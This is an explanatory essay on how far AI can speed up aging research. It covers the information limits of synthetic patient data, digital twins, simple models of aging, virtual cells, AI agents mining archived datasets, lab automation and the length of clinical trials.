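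With so few pairs, an AI system could easily learn a rule that doesn't hold for other treatments. Suppose each of the six treatments either works in people or doesn't. A random rule would have a 1 in 64 chance of being right about all six. If the system tried 1,000 such rules, about 16 would fit all six results by luck, and those results could not show which of the 16, if any, were sound. A more capable system could better discard implausible rules, but only by drawing on other knowledge of biology.

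Some of that knowledge could come from other diseases, since companies have tested thousands of drugs in both animals and people. An AI system could learn from the records of those tests what usually goes wrong, such as a dose that people cannot tolerate. But it would need the records of failures as much as those of successes, and many of the records are private.

The system could also learn from transfers between animal species. If the ITP's 14 successful treatments are about 15 percent of those it has tested, the program has tested roughly 90 in mice. A laboratory could test the same treatments in worms within months to help show how often worm results hold in mice. Austad and colleagues say there are currently too few data to estimate this.

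A trial called TRIAD is testing whether rapamycin lengthens the lives of pet dogs, which share their owners' homes and get many of the same diseases. The trial should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9 percent change in lifespan. If rapamycin worked in dogs as it has in mice, it would be more likely to work in people. But a rule for predicting one species' results from another's might hold between worms and mice, or mice and dogs, and still fail in humans, so researchers would need some human results to check it.

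Those results would take years, but researchers could collect many of them at once. Twenty parallel trials like TAME, each testing a different drug with a known effect in mice, would take six years and cost about $1 billion, roughly as much as the most expensive osteoporosis trials. They would yield 20 pairs of mouse and human results, which is about the number of trials SABRE had for each of its comparisons, although trials the size of TAME would miss modest effects. Austad and colleagues consider such parallel testing too expensive, and even TAME is still unfunded.

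## Synthetic patients and simulated biology

If twenty more trials like TAME would cost too much, researchers could try to replace some of the patients with artificial ones. They could train a model on real patients' records and draw new records from it, which gives synthetic data. Or they could write down the causes of aging and how fast each acts, then compute what would happen to a person over time, which is mechanistic simulation. People often call both "simulated patients", but only mechanistic simulation could in principle predict the effects of a drug that nobody has taken, because drawing more records adds no information that the original records lacked.

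### Why a million artificial patients add no knowledge

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients die within a year. The best estimate of the risk is 5 percent, but luck affects how many people die, so the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.6 to 6.4 percent:

$$0.05 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} \approx 0.05 \pm 0.014$$

Suppose a researcher fits a model to these patients and draws a million artificial patients from it, of whom about 50,000 die. Putting a million into the formula instead of 1,000 shrinks the range to between 4.96 and 5.04 percent. But the artificial death rate is 5 percent only because 50 of the original patients died. If the true risk is 6 percent and fewer of the original patients died by chance, the artificial patients will have the same low death rate. A range calculated this way would contain the true risk only about one time in twenty, instead of nineteen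 times in twenty.

In a drug trial, the same mistake could make a useless drug look effective. Suppose 22 of 500 people on the drug die, compared with 28 of 500 on a placebo. Chance could easily produce that gap. If the researcher expanded the trial to a million artificial patients with the same death rates, the gap would grow to about 6,000 deaths, roughly 27 times the typical chance variation. Since chance nearly always leaves some gap between two groups, almost every useless drug would appear either to help or to harm. In a simulation study, *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere, Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023) found that treating synthetic records as real produced far too many false positives, even when the estimates were right on average. A previously proposed correction did not solve the problem for deep generative models.

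A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes the point general. Call the true risk $\theta$, the real records $D$ and the synthetic records $S$. The model that produces $S$ has no access to $\theta$ except through $D$, so:

$$\theta \to D \to S \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(\theta; S) \le I(\theta; D)$$

Here $I(\theta; D)$ is how much seeing $D$ reduces our uncertainty about $\theta$. The inequality holds for any number of artificial records and any model, so a more intelligent AI could not violate it.

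Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026) proved in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* that synthetic records add no information about the true risk for someone who also has the real records. Once the real records are known, the probability of generating any given synthetic record depends on the model and not on the true risk. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) compares generating synthetic data to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but no detail.

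AI companies nevertheless train models very successfully on material that other models wrote, which seems to contradict the theorem. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, explain that this works when something outside the model checks the material. In mathematics, a proof checker rejects the wrong proofs, and each rejection tells the model something it did not know. If $V$ is the outside check, the available information becomes:

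$$I(\theta; D, V) = I(\theta; D) + I(\theta; V \mid D)$$

The last term is what the check adds to the original data. For an artificial patient who has a stroke at 74, the equivalent check would be to find out how often real people with the same history have strokes at that age. That requires the follow-up data that was missing in the first place.

### What synthetic records are good for

Shmatko and colleagues tested how much of the information in real records is kept in synthetic ones. They used Delphi-2M, their disease-prediction model, to generate artificial medical histories from birth, then trained a second version only on those histories. On real UK Biobank volunteers, the second version had an average AUC of 0.74, compared with about 0.76 for the original.

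A model trained only on synthetic records predicted real diseases almost as well as the original model, which was trained on the records of real volunteers. All the patterns the second model learned came from those volunteers, and some were lost. The result shows that synthetic records can preserve information, but it gives no sign that they create any, since the second model did slightly worse than the first.

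The second version would also inherit the first one's gaps. Delphi-2M could generate ten million artificial 90-year-olds, but they would all be based on the few real ones in UK Biobank.

Most people who make synthetic medical histories want to share data without exposing patients, rather than to create knowledge. Perkonoja, Auranen and Virta (2025), in *Methods for Generating and Evaluating Synthetic Longitudinal Patient Data*, reviewed 36 studies and found that 64 percent aimed to publish data while protecting privacy. Another 22 percent aimed to publish data but took no specific steps to protect or measure privacy. Loni, Poursalim and colleagues (2025), in *A review on generative AI models for synthetic medical text, time series*, found that privacy was an aim in 16 of 17 studies of longitudinal records. Scarcity was a more common motive for signals such as heart tracings, where 12 of 22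 studies aimed to address it.

*Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data* (Miletic and Sariyar, 2025) reviewed 115 studies and found that few paid much attention to whether statistical conclusions drawn from the synthetic data would be valid. Only 30 percent measured privacy, even though protecting it is often the reason for generating synthetic data.

Synthetic records could still speed up aging research. The SABRE team, which showed that bone density could stand in for fractures, spent years negotiating for trial data. With synthetic copies, researchers could write and test their analysis during such negotiations, then run it once on the real records. This would reduce the delay from negotiating access, but researchers would still have to wait for people to age.

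### Artificial tables that do help

TabPFN, the foundation model behind the aging clock for assisted-living residents, learned entirely from artificial data, and it often predicts better than models trained only on real data. It does not violate the information limit, because its training tables were not drawn from a model of any particular group of patients. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe how they made them:

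1. They drew a random network of causes, in which each variable depends on some of the others.
2. They fed random numbers through the network to fill a table, then picked some variables as the measurements and one as the outcome to predict.
3. They hid some of the outcomes and trained the model to work them out from the rest of the table.
4. They repeated this with about 100 million tables, each from a different network.

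In tests on real tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN beat the best existing methods in seconds, even when those had been tuned for hours. *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a million rows, still pretraining only on artificial tables.

The gain comes from assumptions about what real tables tend to look like. To see how much a good assumption can help, suppose the 1,000 patients above include 100 people of each age from 70 to 79. A researcher who estimates the risk at each age separately has only about five deaths per age, so each estimate will typically be off by about 45 percent. If the researcher instead assumes that risk doubles every eight years, in line with the Gompertz law, there is only one number to estimate, and all 50 deaths can be used to estimate it. The typical error falls to about 14 percent. Reaching that accuracy without the assumption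 would take ten times as many patients. If the assumption is wrong, though, the estimates will have an additional error that the 14 percent does not include.

Synthetic datasets have an advantage over real ones for testing models that predict survival, because the designer knows when every simulated patient dies. Real studies usually end while many participants are still alive, so nobody knows when those people will die. The designer of a synthetic dataset can hide the deaths that occur after a chosen cutoff, as the end of a real study would, and then score the model's predictions against them.

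Early models of this kind did no better than older methods. In *SurvPFN*, Böhm, Purucker and colleagues (2026) trained one on millions of artificial survival problems and tested it on 22 real datasets. It was competitive, but the Cox model, a standard statistical method from 1972, did best. A few months later, in *SurvICL*, Alberge, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) reported a model that won 82.9 percent of its head-to-head comparisons on 63 real datasets. The Cox model came second with 71.3 percent.

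Better assumptions were an important part of that improvement. The Cox model assumes that a risk factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount forever. Alberge and colleagues generated tables in which the effect could fade over time, as often happens in patients, and these worked better than tables based on the Cox assumption. Zhang, Maddix Robinson and colleagues (2025) say in *Mitra* that work on such models has shifted from designing the networks to designing the artificial data.

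The advantage is not universal. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier version of TabPFN with twelve standard methods on twelve medical tasks. TabPFN beat the best standard method on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02 in AUC. The comparison slightly favored the standard methods, because it used the best of the twelve on each task. Some of the datasets also had over 100,000 patients, and built-in assumptions matter less when data are plentiful.

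Models like TabPFN could extract more information from an aging trial of a few hundred people. TabPFN's assumptions are about tables in general, so they include no information about what an untested drug does. A more capable AI system might add assumptions about biology, such as how failing kidneys strain the heart. If correct, these would add knowledge from outside the dataset, but someone would have to have gathered the evidence for them.

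### Digital twins in place of a control group

In a clinical trial, a digital twin is a model's forecast of how an individual participant would have fared without the treatment. These forecasts can make a trial smaller in two ways.

The cautious way keeps the randomized control group and uses the forecasts to adjust for differences between participants. If someone on the drug declines less than forecast, that is better evidence for the drug than if the model had expected little decline anyway. The number of people needed falls from $N$ to roughly:

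$$N' = N\,(1 - r^2)$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between forecast and actual outcomes. HealthFormer, the model trained on detailed measurements of 15,000 people, forecast six-month changes from starting measurements with $r = 0.39$, which would reduce a trial's size by about 15 percent. Individual deaths are much harder to forecast. If 5 percent of participants die and the model has an AUC of 0.70, the reduction is only 3 or 4 percent.

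The radical design gives everyone the drug and compares them with their digital twins. If the twins' forecasts were perfect, this could cut the number of participants by three-quarters, because nobody is on a placebo and the forecasts would add no chance variation. For a drug that slows aging, the number of people needed is inversely proportional to the cube of the trial's length, so a ten-year trial that kept all its participants could instead finish in a little over six years.

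But the forecasts would have to be almost exactly right. Over six years, a drug that slowed aging by a tenth would lower the death rate by less than 3 percent on average. If the model overestimated the untreated death rate by 3 percent, a useless drug would look effective, and enrolling more people would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Errors of that size are likely because people who volunteer for studies tend to be healthier than average, and UK Biobank's volunteers are also wealthier and better educated. Miletic and Sariyar note that digital twins need artificial data that closely match real patients' histories, yet few of the studies they reviewed checked for clinical realism.

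A randomized control group accounts for these differences even if no one knows what they are, so digital twins work best as a supplement to it. Even perfect twins would predict only what happens without the drug, so researchers would still have to give it to real people and wait for the results.

### Kurzweil's simulators

To forecast how patients would fare on a new drug, a model needs information about how the drug acts on the body. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2024) predicted that by the end of the 2020s, biological simulators would model these effects and produce some important safety and efficacy data in hours instead of years.

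Kurzweil acknowledged that a simulation might miss something and make a dangerous drug look safe, but argued that simulated trials could include far more patients, with many combinations of diseases and backgrounds, and that faster approval would save lives. The point about faster approval is a good one, but adding simulated patients helps only if the simulator is right about the biology, because a side effect it leaves out will be missing for every patient.

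Kurzweil's claim is also fairly modest, since it covers only "some" of the data. Simulators might soon predict how quickly the body clears a drug or whether the drug will damage the liver, because laboratories can check such predictions within weeks. Predicting how a drug affects aging over thirty years would require a reliable model of aging.

### A model of aging with five parameters

Uri Alon, a systems biologist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, has developed one of the best-known candidates. It began with an experiment on senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but stay in the body and cause inflammation. *Senescent cell turnover slows with age* (Karin, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Alon's group, found that young mice clear half of these cells within days, while old mice take weeks.

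Alon's teaching chapter on the *houses, garbage, and trucks model* uses a city to explain the idea. Houses produce garbage, and trucks take it away. New houses are built steadily and none are demolished, but the number of trucks stays the same, so eventually the trucks can't keep up. In the body, the garbage is damage such as senescent cells, the houses are whatever produces that damage, and the trucks include the immune cells that remove it.

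The saturating-removal model puts this into an equation:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \eta t - \frac{\beta X}{\kappa + X} + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\xi(t)$$

$X$ is the amount of damage and $t$ is age. The first term is production, which rises steadily at a rate set by $\eta$. The second is removal, which cannot exceed $\beta$ and reaches half of $\beta$ when $X$ equals $\kappa$. The third is random variation of strength $\epsilon$, from things like infections and poor sleep. The person dies when $X$ first crosses a threshold, $X_c$.

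Ignoring the random term, damage settles where production equals removal:

$$X \approx \kappa\,\frac{\eta t}{\beta - \eta t}$$

Suppose production would reach the trucks' full capacity at age 100. Damage is then $\kappa$ at age 50, $9\kappa$ at 90, and $19\kappa$ at 95. Production less than doubles between 50 and 95, but by 95 the trucks have almost no spare capacity. The same bad week that a 50-year-old easily recovers from can push a 95-year-old over the threshold.

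When the trucks are close to capacity, the equation implies that the logarithm of the hazard rises in roughly a straight line with age:

$$\ln h(t) \approx \text{constant} + \frac{\eta X_c}{\epsilon}\,t$$

The model uses only five numbers to reproduce the Gompertz law, the exponential rise in death rates with adult age. *Foundations of Gerophysics*, a report on a scientific meeting, says it also reproduces the slower rise in death rates at very old ages, the rise and late decline in new cases of many diseases, and the steady loss of physical function.

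The model can also help infer how a treatment works from its survival curve. If a drug halves $\eta$, a person reaches every stage of decline at twice the age, so the curve stretches but keeps its shape. If a drug speeds up removal or raises the threshold, the curve becomes steeper, with more people staying healthy until late and then dying within a short period. In *Extending maximal human lifespan*, Alon points out that survival curves from mice treated with partial reprogramming, which briefly switches on genes that make cells more youthful, look roughly stretched, which fits a treatment that lowers $\eta$.

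Mouse data alone could not show whether a drug that extends life by 25 percent in mice would also add 25 percent in people or just a few months. If the drug cuts $\eta$ by the same fraction in both species, the model predicts the same percentage gain. Alon's group has fitted human death rates using the mouse parameters, except that production rises about 60 times more slowly.

### What the five parameters leave out

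The model does not predict how much a given drug changes $\eta$ in people. Alon expects a drug like rapamycin to add perhaps a few years to human life, far less than the roughly 25 percent it adds to mouse lives. The equation is equally consistent with a gain of twenty years, two years or nothing. Someone has to measure the drug's effect on $\eta$, which requires knowing what $\eta$ and $X$ are in the human body.

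The identity of the damage is uncertain. Fight Aging!'s *Fitting a Damage Accumulation Model of Aging* quotes a paper that says $X$ may be chemically different in each species. Senescent cells are a plausible candidate in mice, but a drug that removed them would do little for a species in which other damage mattered more.

If people differed in $\eta$ or $\beta$ by more than a few percent, some of them should live to 140, and nobody has. Alon calls it a mystery why these two parameters vary so little when people differ in almost every other biological trait, though he suggests that lowering damage production may take several rare mutations at once.

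Reproducing the Gompertz law is weaker evidence for Alon's model than it seems, because very different models also reproduce it. *The Gompertz Law emerges naturally from the inter-dependencies between sub-components* lists several, some based on accumulating damage and others on the loss of an abstract "vitality". *Exponential increase in mortality with age is a generic property* (2020) derives the law from a simple system whose repair rate declines with age, whereas in Alon's model the maximum repair rate stays fixed. The two models could differ on whether a drug should boost repair or reduce damage. Human death rates alone would not be enough to decide between them, which is the same identifiability problem that affects snapshots.

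Survival curves can also mislead about health. *Slowed Gompertzian ageing in long-lived C. elegans results from expansion of decrepitude* (Zhang and Gems, 2026) followed individual worms and found that treatments that slowed the rise in death rate did not slow biological aging. The longer-lived worms spent more time in a decrepit state, and a person might reasonably turn down a drug with that effect.

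The model implies that the risk of death keeps rising after age 105, where the data are still too sparse to test this. It also implies that old people who take drugs that kill senescent cells should take them about once every one or two months, because the cells take roughly that long to return. Researchers could test this second prediction without waiting decades.

### Virtual cells against simple baselines

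Another approach is to build up from cells. Most virtual-cell models learn from past experiments how cells respond to a drug or a genetic change, rather than simulating the cell's mechanisms, so the information limit applies to them too.

A typical test switches off a gene whose disruption was not in the model's training data and compares the predicted activity of the cell's other genes with the measured activity. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, ran tests like this on five foundation models and two other deep-learning models, none of which beat deliberately simple methods. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), working at Pfizer, also found in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* that a simple method outperformed the best deep-learning models.

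*Systema* compared three established models with simple baselines across ten datasets, and the baselines did about as well. One baseline ignores which gene was switched off and always predicts the average of all the disturbed cells. Cells probably react to many disturbances in similar ways, so the average is often close. But this method can't help a researcher choose between a thousand drugs, because it predicts the same effect for all of them.

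A tie with a simple baseline may therefore reflect the scoring as much as the models. *VCBench* (2026) reports that simple methods can match the overall pattern well while making large errors about which genes a disturbance affects. Scores that focus on those effects sometimes favor deep learning. Two other papers from 2026, *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* and *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, again favored simple methods. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the question open.

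Virtual cells may well improve quickly, because laboratories can run thousands of new cell experiments in a few weeks and use the results to correct the models. Alon, who used to be skeptical about AI in drug design, now expects foundation models of cells and organs. But even a perfect virtual cell would only predict what happens in a dish over days. Predicting what happens in a person over decades would also take a model of how cells and organs interact over time, and data to check it.

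### Can a coarse model be good enough?

Miller objected that biology has no first principles from which to simulate a body, and a commenter replied that simplified models could be enough. Alon's equation supports the reply because it reproduces several of the main facts about aging without including atoms, genes or organs. In *Molecular Systems Biology at 20*, Alon argues that such equations can help researchers translate animal results to people, choose combinations of drugs, and identify treatments that shorten the period of illness before death.

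Researchers can also use coarse models to explore questions that no trial could answer. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* estimates that the median lifespan would be 146 to 194 years if medicine eliminated every cause of aging except the mutations that build up in people's cells. It treats the organs as parts that can each tolerate a limited number of failures, and assumes that nobody gets a transplant, that nothing slows the mutations, and that other risks of death stay at the level of today's 30-year-olds. Those assumptions may be wrong, and nobody could check the estimate for more than a century. The estimate is still useful because it suggests that treatments that leave mutations alone could at most roughly double human lifespan.

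Miller's objection still applies in a narrower form. A model built from physical laws could, in theory, predict what a new molecule does, but researchers would have to measure that before they could use a coarse model. For an aging drug, they might measure within months how much it slows the production of damage or speeds up its removal, then use the model to project the effect over decades. The early measurement would be a surrogate endpoint. It could be more trustworthy than an aging clock because the theory behind the model would explain why the marker should matter, but researchers would still need to compare the model's projections with real outcomes.

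Researchers could test the model in mice first. They would repeat some of the Interventions Testing Program's successful and unsuccessful treatments, measure damage after a few months, and use the model to predict which treatments would work and how the survival curves would change. This would be a demanding test and would take about three years. A test in people would take longer and would need treatments that are known to work.

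Predicting harm is harder. A model with a single kind of damage cannot produce a cancer that appears only after years of treatment. Someone could add cancer to the model, but only if they suspected that the drug might cause it. A simulator built on what cardiologists believed before the CAST trial would have predicted that flecainide saved lives, and simulating more patients would not have revealed the mistake.

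## Whether AI can collect the missing data faster

The CAST trial revealed the cardiologists' mistake within ten months. The best reply to the scarcity argument is therefore that AI can help people collect the missing data sooner. Amodei's virtual biologist would do this by planning experiments and directing robots and people to carry them out.

To collect new data, someone has to choose an experiment, pay for it, get permission, prepare materials or recruit volunteers, wait for cells or bodies to respond, and analyze the results. AI could make some of these steps almost instant. How much faster the whole process becomes depends on how long the other steps take.

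### Old experiments that nobody analyzed for aging

The quickest way to get data is to reuse what others have already collected. Biologists who measure gene activity or DNA methylation usually deposit their results in the Gene Expression Omnibus, a public archive. Most were studying something other than aging, and almost none checked whether their treatments changed an animal's biological age.

*Autonomous AI Agents Discover Aging Interventions from Millions of Molecular Profiles* (Ying, Tyshkovskiy and colleagues, 2025) describes ClockBase Agent, a system that searches molecular data for treatments that affect aging. The researchers gathered about 2 million human and mouse samples and ran more than 40 aging clocks on them. They searched 13,211 mouse datasets for treatments using three AI agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now well behind the best models. One agent wrote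 and ran the statistical code, another interpreted the results using published research, and a third scored each treatment for plausibility, novelty and the quality of the experiment.

The agents made 43,529 comparisons between treated and untreated samples and found a significant change in biological age in 5,756 of them. More than 500 treatments or genetic changes lowered biological age, but a larger number raised it. Of the FDA-approved drugs with a significant effect, 78 lowered it and 136 raised it.

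Two bioinformaticians reviewed 100 of the analyses and found mistakes in fewer than 1 percent of the items they could assess, so the agents seem to have done the statistics well. It is less clear that a lower clock reading means slower aging. One of the changes that lowered the clocks' estimate of biological age was extra miR-155, which seems unlikely to slow aging because it promotes inflammation.

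Ying and colleagues compared their strongest results with databases of known effects on lifespan. The direction of the effect agreed for 17 of the 21 genes and all 5 drugs that appeared in both. This agreement is encouraging, but the test was not demanding. One of the five drugs was metformin, which did not lengthen mouse lives on its own in the Interventions Testing Program. The clock was also trained partly on data from animals given treatments that change lifespan, so its training data may have included some of the other drugs. The remaining 274 drug results had no lifespan record to check against.

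The team then tested one high-scoring drug, ouabain, by giving it to 20-month-old male mice on and off for three months. Signs of frailty, such as tremor and a poor coat, increased in the untreated mice but not in the treated ones. The treated mice's hearts also pumped more blood, but ouabain is a type of heart drug that would be expected to do that whether or not it slows aging. Brain immune cells looked less inflamed in the hippocampus but no different in the cortex. The team did not measure lifespan.

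Ouabain is a weak example of something biologists had missed. Researchers had already given it to old female mice in the experiment that produced the archived data, and earlier work had found that it improved old mice's immune and physical function. But the agents did pick it out from thousands of other treatments, which would have taken people a very long time.

Archive mining saves the time spent on analysis and the time other laboratories have already spent waiting for results, but researchers still have to wait for new tests. The ouabain experiment took three months, and following the mice until they died would have taken perhaps another year. The archive also covers only treatments that someone has tried, and its samples rarely come with decades of follow-up.

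Messy records are a smaller obstacle. In *agents in biology*, Luebbert describes asking several AI agents to fetch virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest agent made too many errors to build a reliable dataset, but accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent once the agents could use a conventional program to retrieve the records. *MethylCurate* takes a similar approach to methylation data, combining fixed programs with language models that interpret inconsistent labels. Aging researchers will probably soon be able to search every public dataset within days.

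### A one-day search and a slow confirmation

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents had found an undescribed enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Anthropic's scientists asked agents running its Claude Mythos 5 model to look for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents narrowed a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins to about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

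The system that attracted attention has an enzyme gene, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, similar to the repeats where CRISPR stores the guides that direct it to its targets. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs, but they have not shown that the enzyme is active, and in mid-October nobody knew what the system did.

Credit for the discovery is also disputed. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Claude's result "essentially the same finding" as Mestre's unpublished work. Mestre had kept drafts and analyses on a private Claude account. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thinks a more likely explanation is that people guided the search more than the company implied. Anthropic's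 *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the scientists' contribution as "only high-level direction". According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the company has said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

The dispute affects how much of the speed we should attribute to AI. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that the Copenhagen researchers say they had studied these structures since 2022. If the agents found the pattern independently, they did in a day what had taken specialists much longer, but the gain was smaller if human knowledge steered them toward it. Either way, biologists still have to run experiments to find out what the enzyme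 does, and a faster search would not shorten them.

Protein design shows the same contrast. In a test described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude designed small proteins that attached to 14 of 15 targets, a task that has usually taken engineers months per target. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins, which still takes weeks. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most AI discoveries so far have come in fields where people can check results quickly, and that checks in the life sciences are more complex and expensive. An aging drug takes years to check, compared with weeks for these proteins.

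### Choosing better experiments

A good choice of experiment can save more time than a fast laboratory. Suppose biologists have 1,000 possible explanations for why mice decline with age, exactly one of which is right, and each test takes three years because the mice have to grow old. If they tested one explanation at a time, they would need about 500 tests on average, or 1,500 years. If each experiment ruled out half of the remaining explanations, they would need ten rounds, or 30 years. If each could have ten distinguishable results, they would need only three rounds, or nine years. In general:

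$$n \geq \frac{\log N}{\log g}$$

Here $n$ is the number of rounds, $N$ is the number of possible explanations and $g$ is the number of results that each round can distinguish. Real experiments are noisier than this, and aging probably has several causes, so biologists would need more rounds. But the formula shows how intelligence could save decades by reducing the number of rounds, even if mice age no faster.

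Money could have much the same effect. At the usual price of a mouse lifespan study, a funder could test all 1,000 explanations at once for $100 million to $300 million and have the answer in three years.

Designing an informative experiment requires some idea of what might happen, and biologists are often surprised. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* gives the example of Akt1, a gene involved in cell division and protein production. When scientists deleted it in mice, about 40 percent died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal. Even in *E. coli*, the most studied bacterium, hundreds of the roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes have unknown functions. An AI system would therefore probably have to spend its first few rounds of experiments establishing basic facts.

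### Inventing better instruments

A more precise instrument could shorten the wait within each round. Suppose a drug slows aging by a tenth, so treated people fall behind untreated people by 0.1 years per year on a test of biological age. If researchers test everyone at the start and end of a trial, the trial has to last about:

$$T \approx \frac{2\sigma\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)}{s\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical error of one reading, $s$ is the yearly gap between the groups (0.1), $m$ is the number of people in each group, and the $z$ values are the same as in Schoenfeld's formula. With 500 people in each group and a typical error of one year, the trial would take about 2.9 years. If a new instrument cut the error to three months, the trial would take about nine months. The actual reduction would be smaller because people also age at different rates, and a better instrument can't remove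 that variation.

Amodei expects AI to help most with inventions like this. Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that the main limit is skill rather than the time experiments take. McCarty agrees that better tools are essential, because most existing methods take a snapshot of a cell and miss how its molecules change from moment to moment.

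But if someone invents a new instrument in 2028, nobody will have readings from 2008 to compare with who later fell ill. Researchers can produce those readings from blood frozen in 2008 if the instrument works on frozen blood. If it needs living cells or a new kind of scan, they will have to start following people and wait to see who falls ill before anyone can use the instrument as a surrogate endpoint.

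### Automating the laboratory

Robots remove the delays between steps of an experiment that occur when no person is available to start the next one. Inserting a piece of DNA into cells, which most molecular biology experiments require, takes up to a week because it involves several steps that each take between a few hours and a day. A robot that worked through the night could start each step as soon as the previous one ended.

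AI could not make the cells grow faster. Human cells divide about once a day, so a single cell takes about 20 days to become a million. *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes and reach the same number in less than seven hours. McCarty suggests that biologists could save a day or two per experiment by copying DNA in faster-growing organisms, such as a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, or by doing without living cells.

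Cost is another limit. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about 10 cents now, but McCarty reports that it has not fallen since 2020. The DNA for a protein of 1,000 amino acids has 3,000 letters, so it costs about $300. An AI system could design 10,000 such proteins in an afternoon, but the DNA to test them would cost about $3 million.

Experiments also go wrong in ways that a robot might not detect. Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organization FutureHouse, spent six months investigating a failing project before discovering that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. He expects people to stay closely involved until robots can notice things like an oily film in a dish.

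These problems are manageable in the search for a treatment, because laboratories can run many cell experiments at once and each takes days or weeks. Automation would help much less with an experiment that follows mice through old age. If the mice have to live for another year, a robot that saves two weeks of preparation and analysis shortens the study by about 4 percent.

### Why better drugs do not make trials shorter

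The scarcest data come from human trials, which robots can't run. Amodei speculated in an interview that trials might take only a year once AI designed better drugs. Teslo replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to succeed, but the sponsor still has to recruit patients, satisfy regulators, ship the drug to hospitals and wait for the results.

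Osteoporosis is Teslo's main example. Final osteoporosis trials usually succeed, but each needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants, takes three to five years, and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Fractures are infrequent and depend on many things besides bone strength, such as how often a person falls.

Teslo is right that the two variables are different, but both affect how long it takes to get a working drug. If a company tests drugs one at a time, each trial lasts $L$ years and a fraction $p$ of the drugs work, the average time until the first success is:

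$$T = \frac{L}{p}$$

With six-year trials and a 10 percent success rate, the company would need 60 years on average to get its first success. If AI raised the success rate to 50 percent, the company would need 12 years, because far fewer trials would fail. Each trial would still take six years, so the first success would take at least that long even if every drug worked.

Teslo also argues that AI could not reach such high success rates without more human data. Large final trials mainly confirm that a drug works and is safe, while small early trials mainly show how it behaves in the body and how the disease responds. Drug-design models are trained mostly on data from cells and animals, so they would need much more data from people to predict human results with near certainty. Those data come from trials, so the models can improve only as fast as people run trials.

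This is a strong argument about new drugs, but genetic variants and natural experiments, such as the Welsh cutoff for the shingles vaccine, can show what an intervention does in people without a trial. Early trials are also fairly short. If researchers ran many more of them and measured each participant in detail, a model could learn within months how drugs affect inflammation, metabolism or muscle, though a three-month trial would not show what happens after ten years.

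Governments could speed up the early trials without AI. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most of them, and the sponsor only has to notify the national regulator. In the United States, the sponsor normally has to apply to the FDA and get approval from an ethics board. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast.

AI can help with some of the remaining work, such as drafting applications, choosing hospitals and matching patients to trials. Teslo expects these tools to make little difference to the total without regulatory reform. AI companies have also been cautious about letting AI run the whole process. R&D World quotes Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, advising customers not to let Claude write clinical trials and deal with the FDA unsupervised.

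### How far the COVID example applies to aging

Amodei blames much of the delay in drug development on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug, for example, adds only a few months of life and has serious side effects. The COVID vaccines took about nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. If each drug took a year, and researchers could test many at once and needed only a few tries, medicine could change radically within a decade.

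But the vaccine trials also finished quickly because many unvaccinated volunteers were catching the virus. An aging trial would have a similar advantage only if its volunteers were old enough to fall ill or die at a high rate. Even then, a one-year trial that counted deaths would be realistic for a drug that made old people young, but not for one that only slowed aging.

The cancer example is misleading here for a similar reason. Patients with advanced cancer often die within a year or two, so a better drug would shorten the trial. Amodei partly concedes that aging is different, and hopes that AI will speed up the work with better animal models, cell models or simulations. These would have to predict human results more reliably than today's do.

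### Delays set by biology and delays set by people

Much of the delay in aging research is unrelated to how fast people age. TAME, the metformin trial, would last six years, but lack of funding has already delayed it for more than ten.

| Delay | Example | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for illness or death | six years in TAME | a larger effect, more or older volunteers, or a reliable marker |
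| Finding money | more than ten years for TAME | about $50 million |
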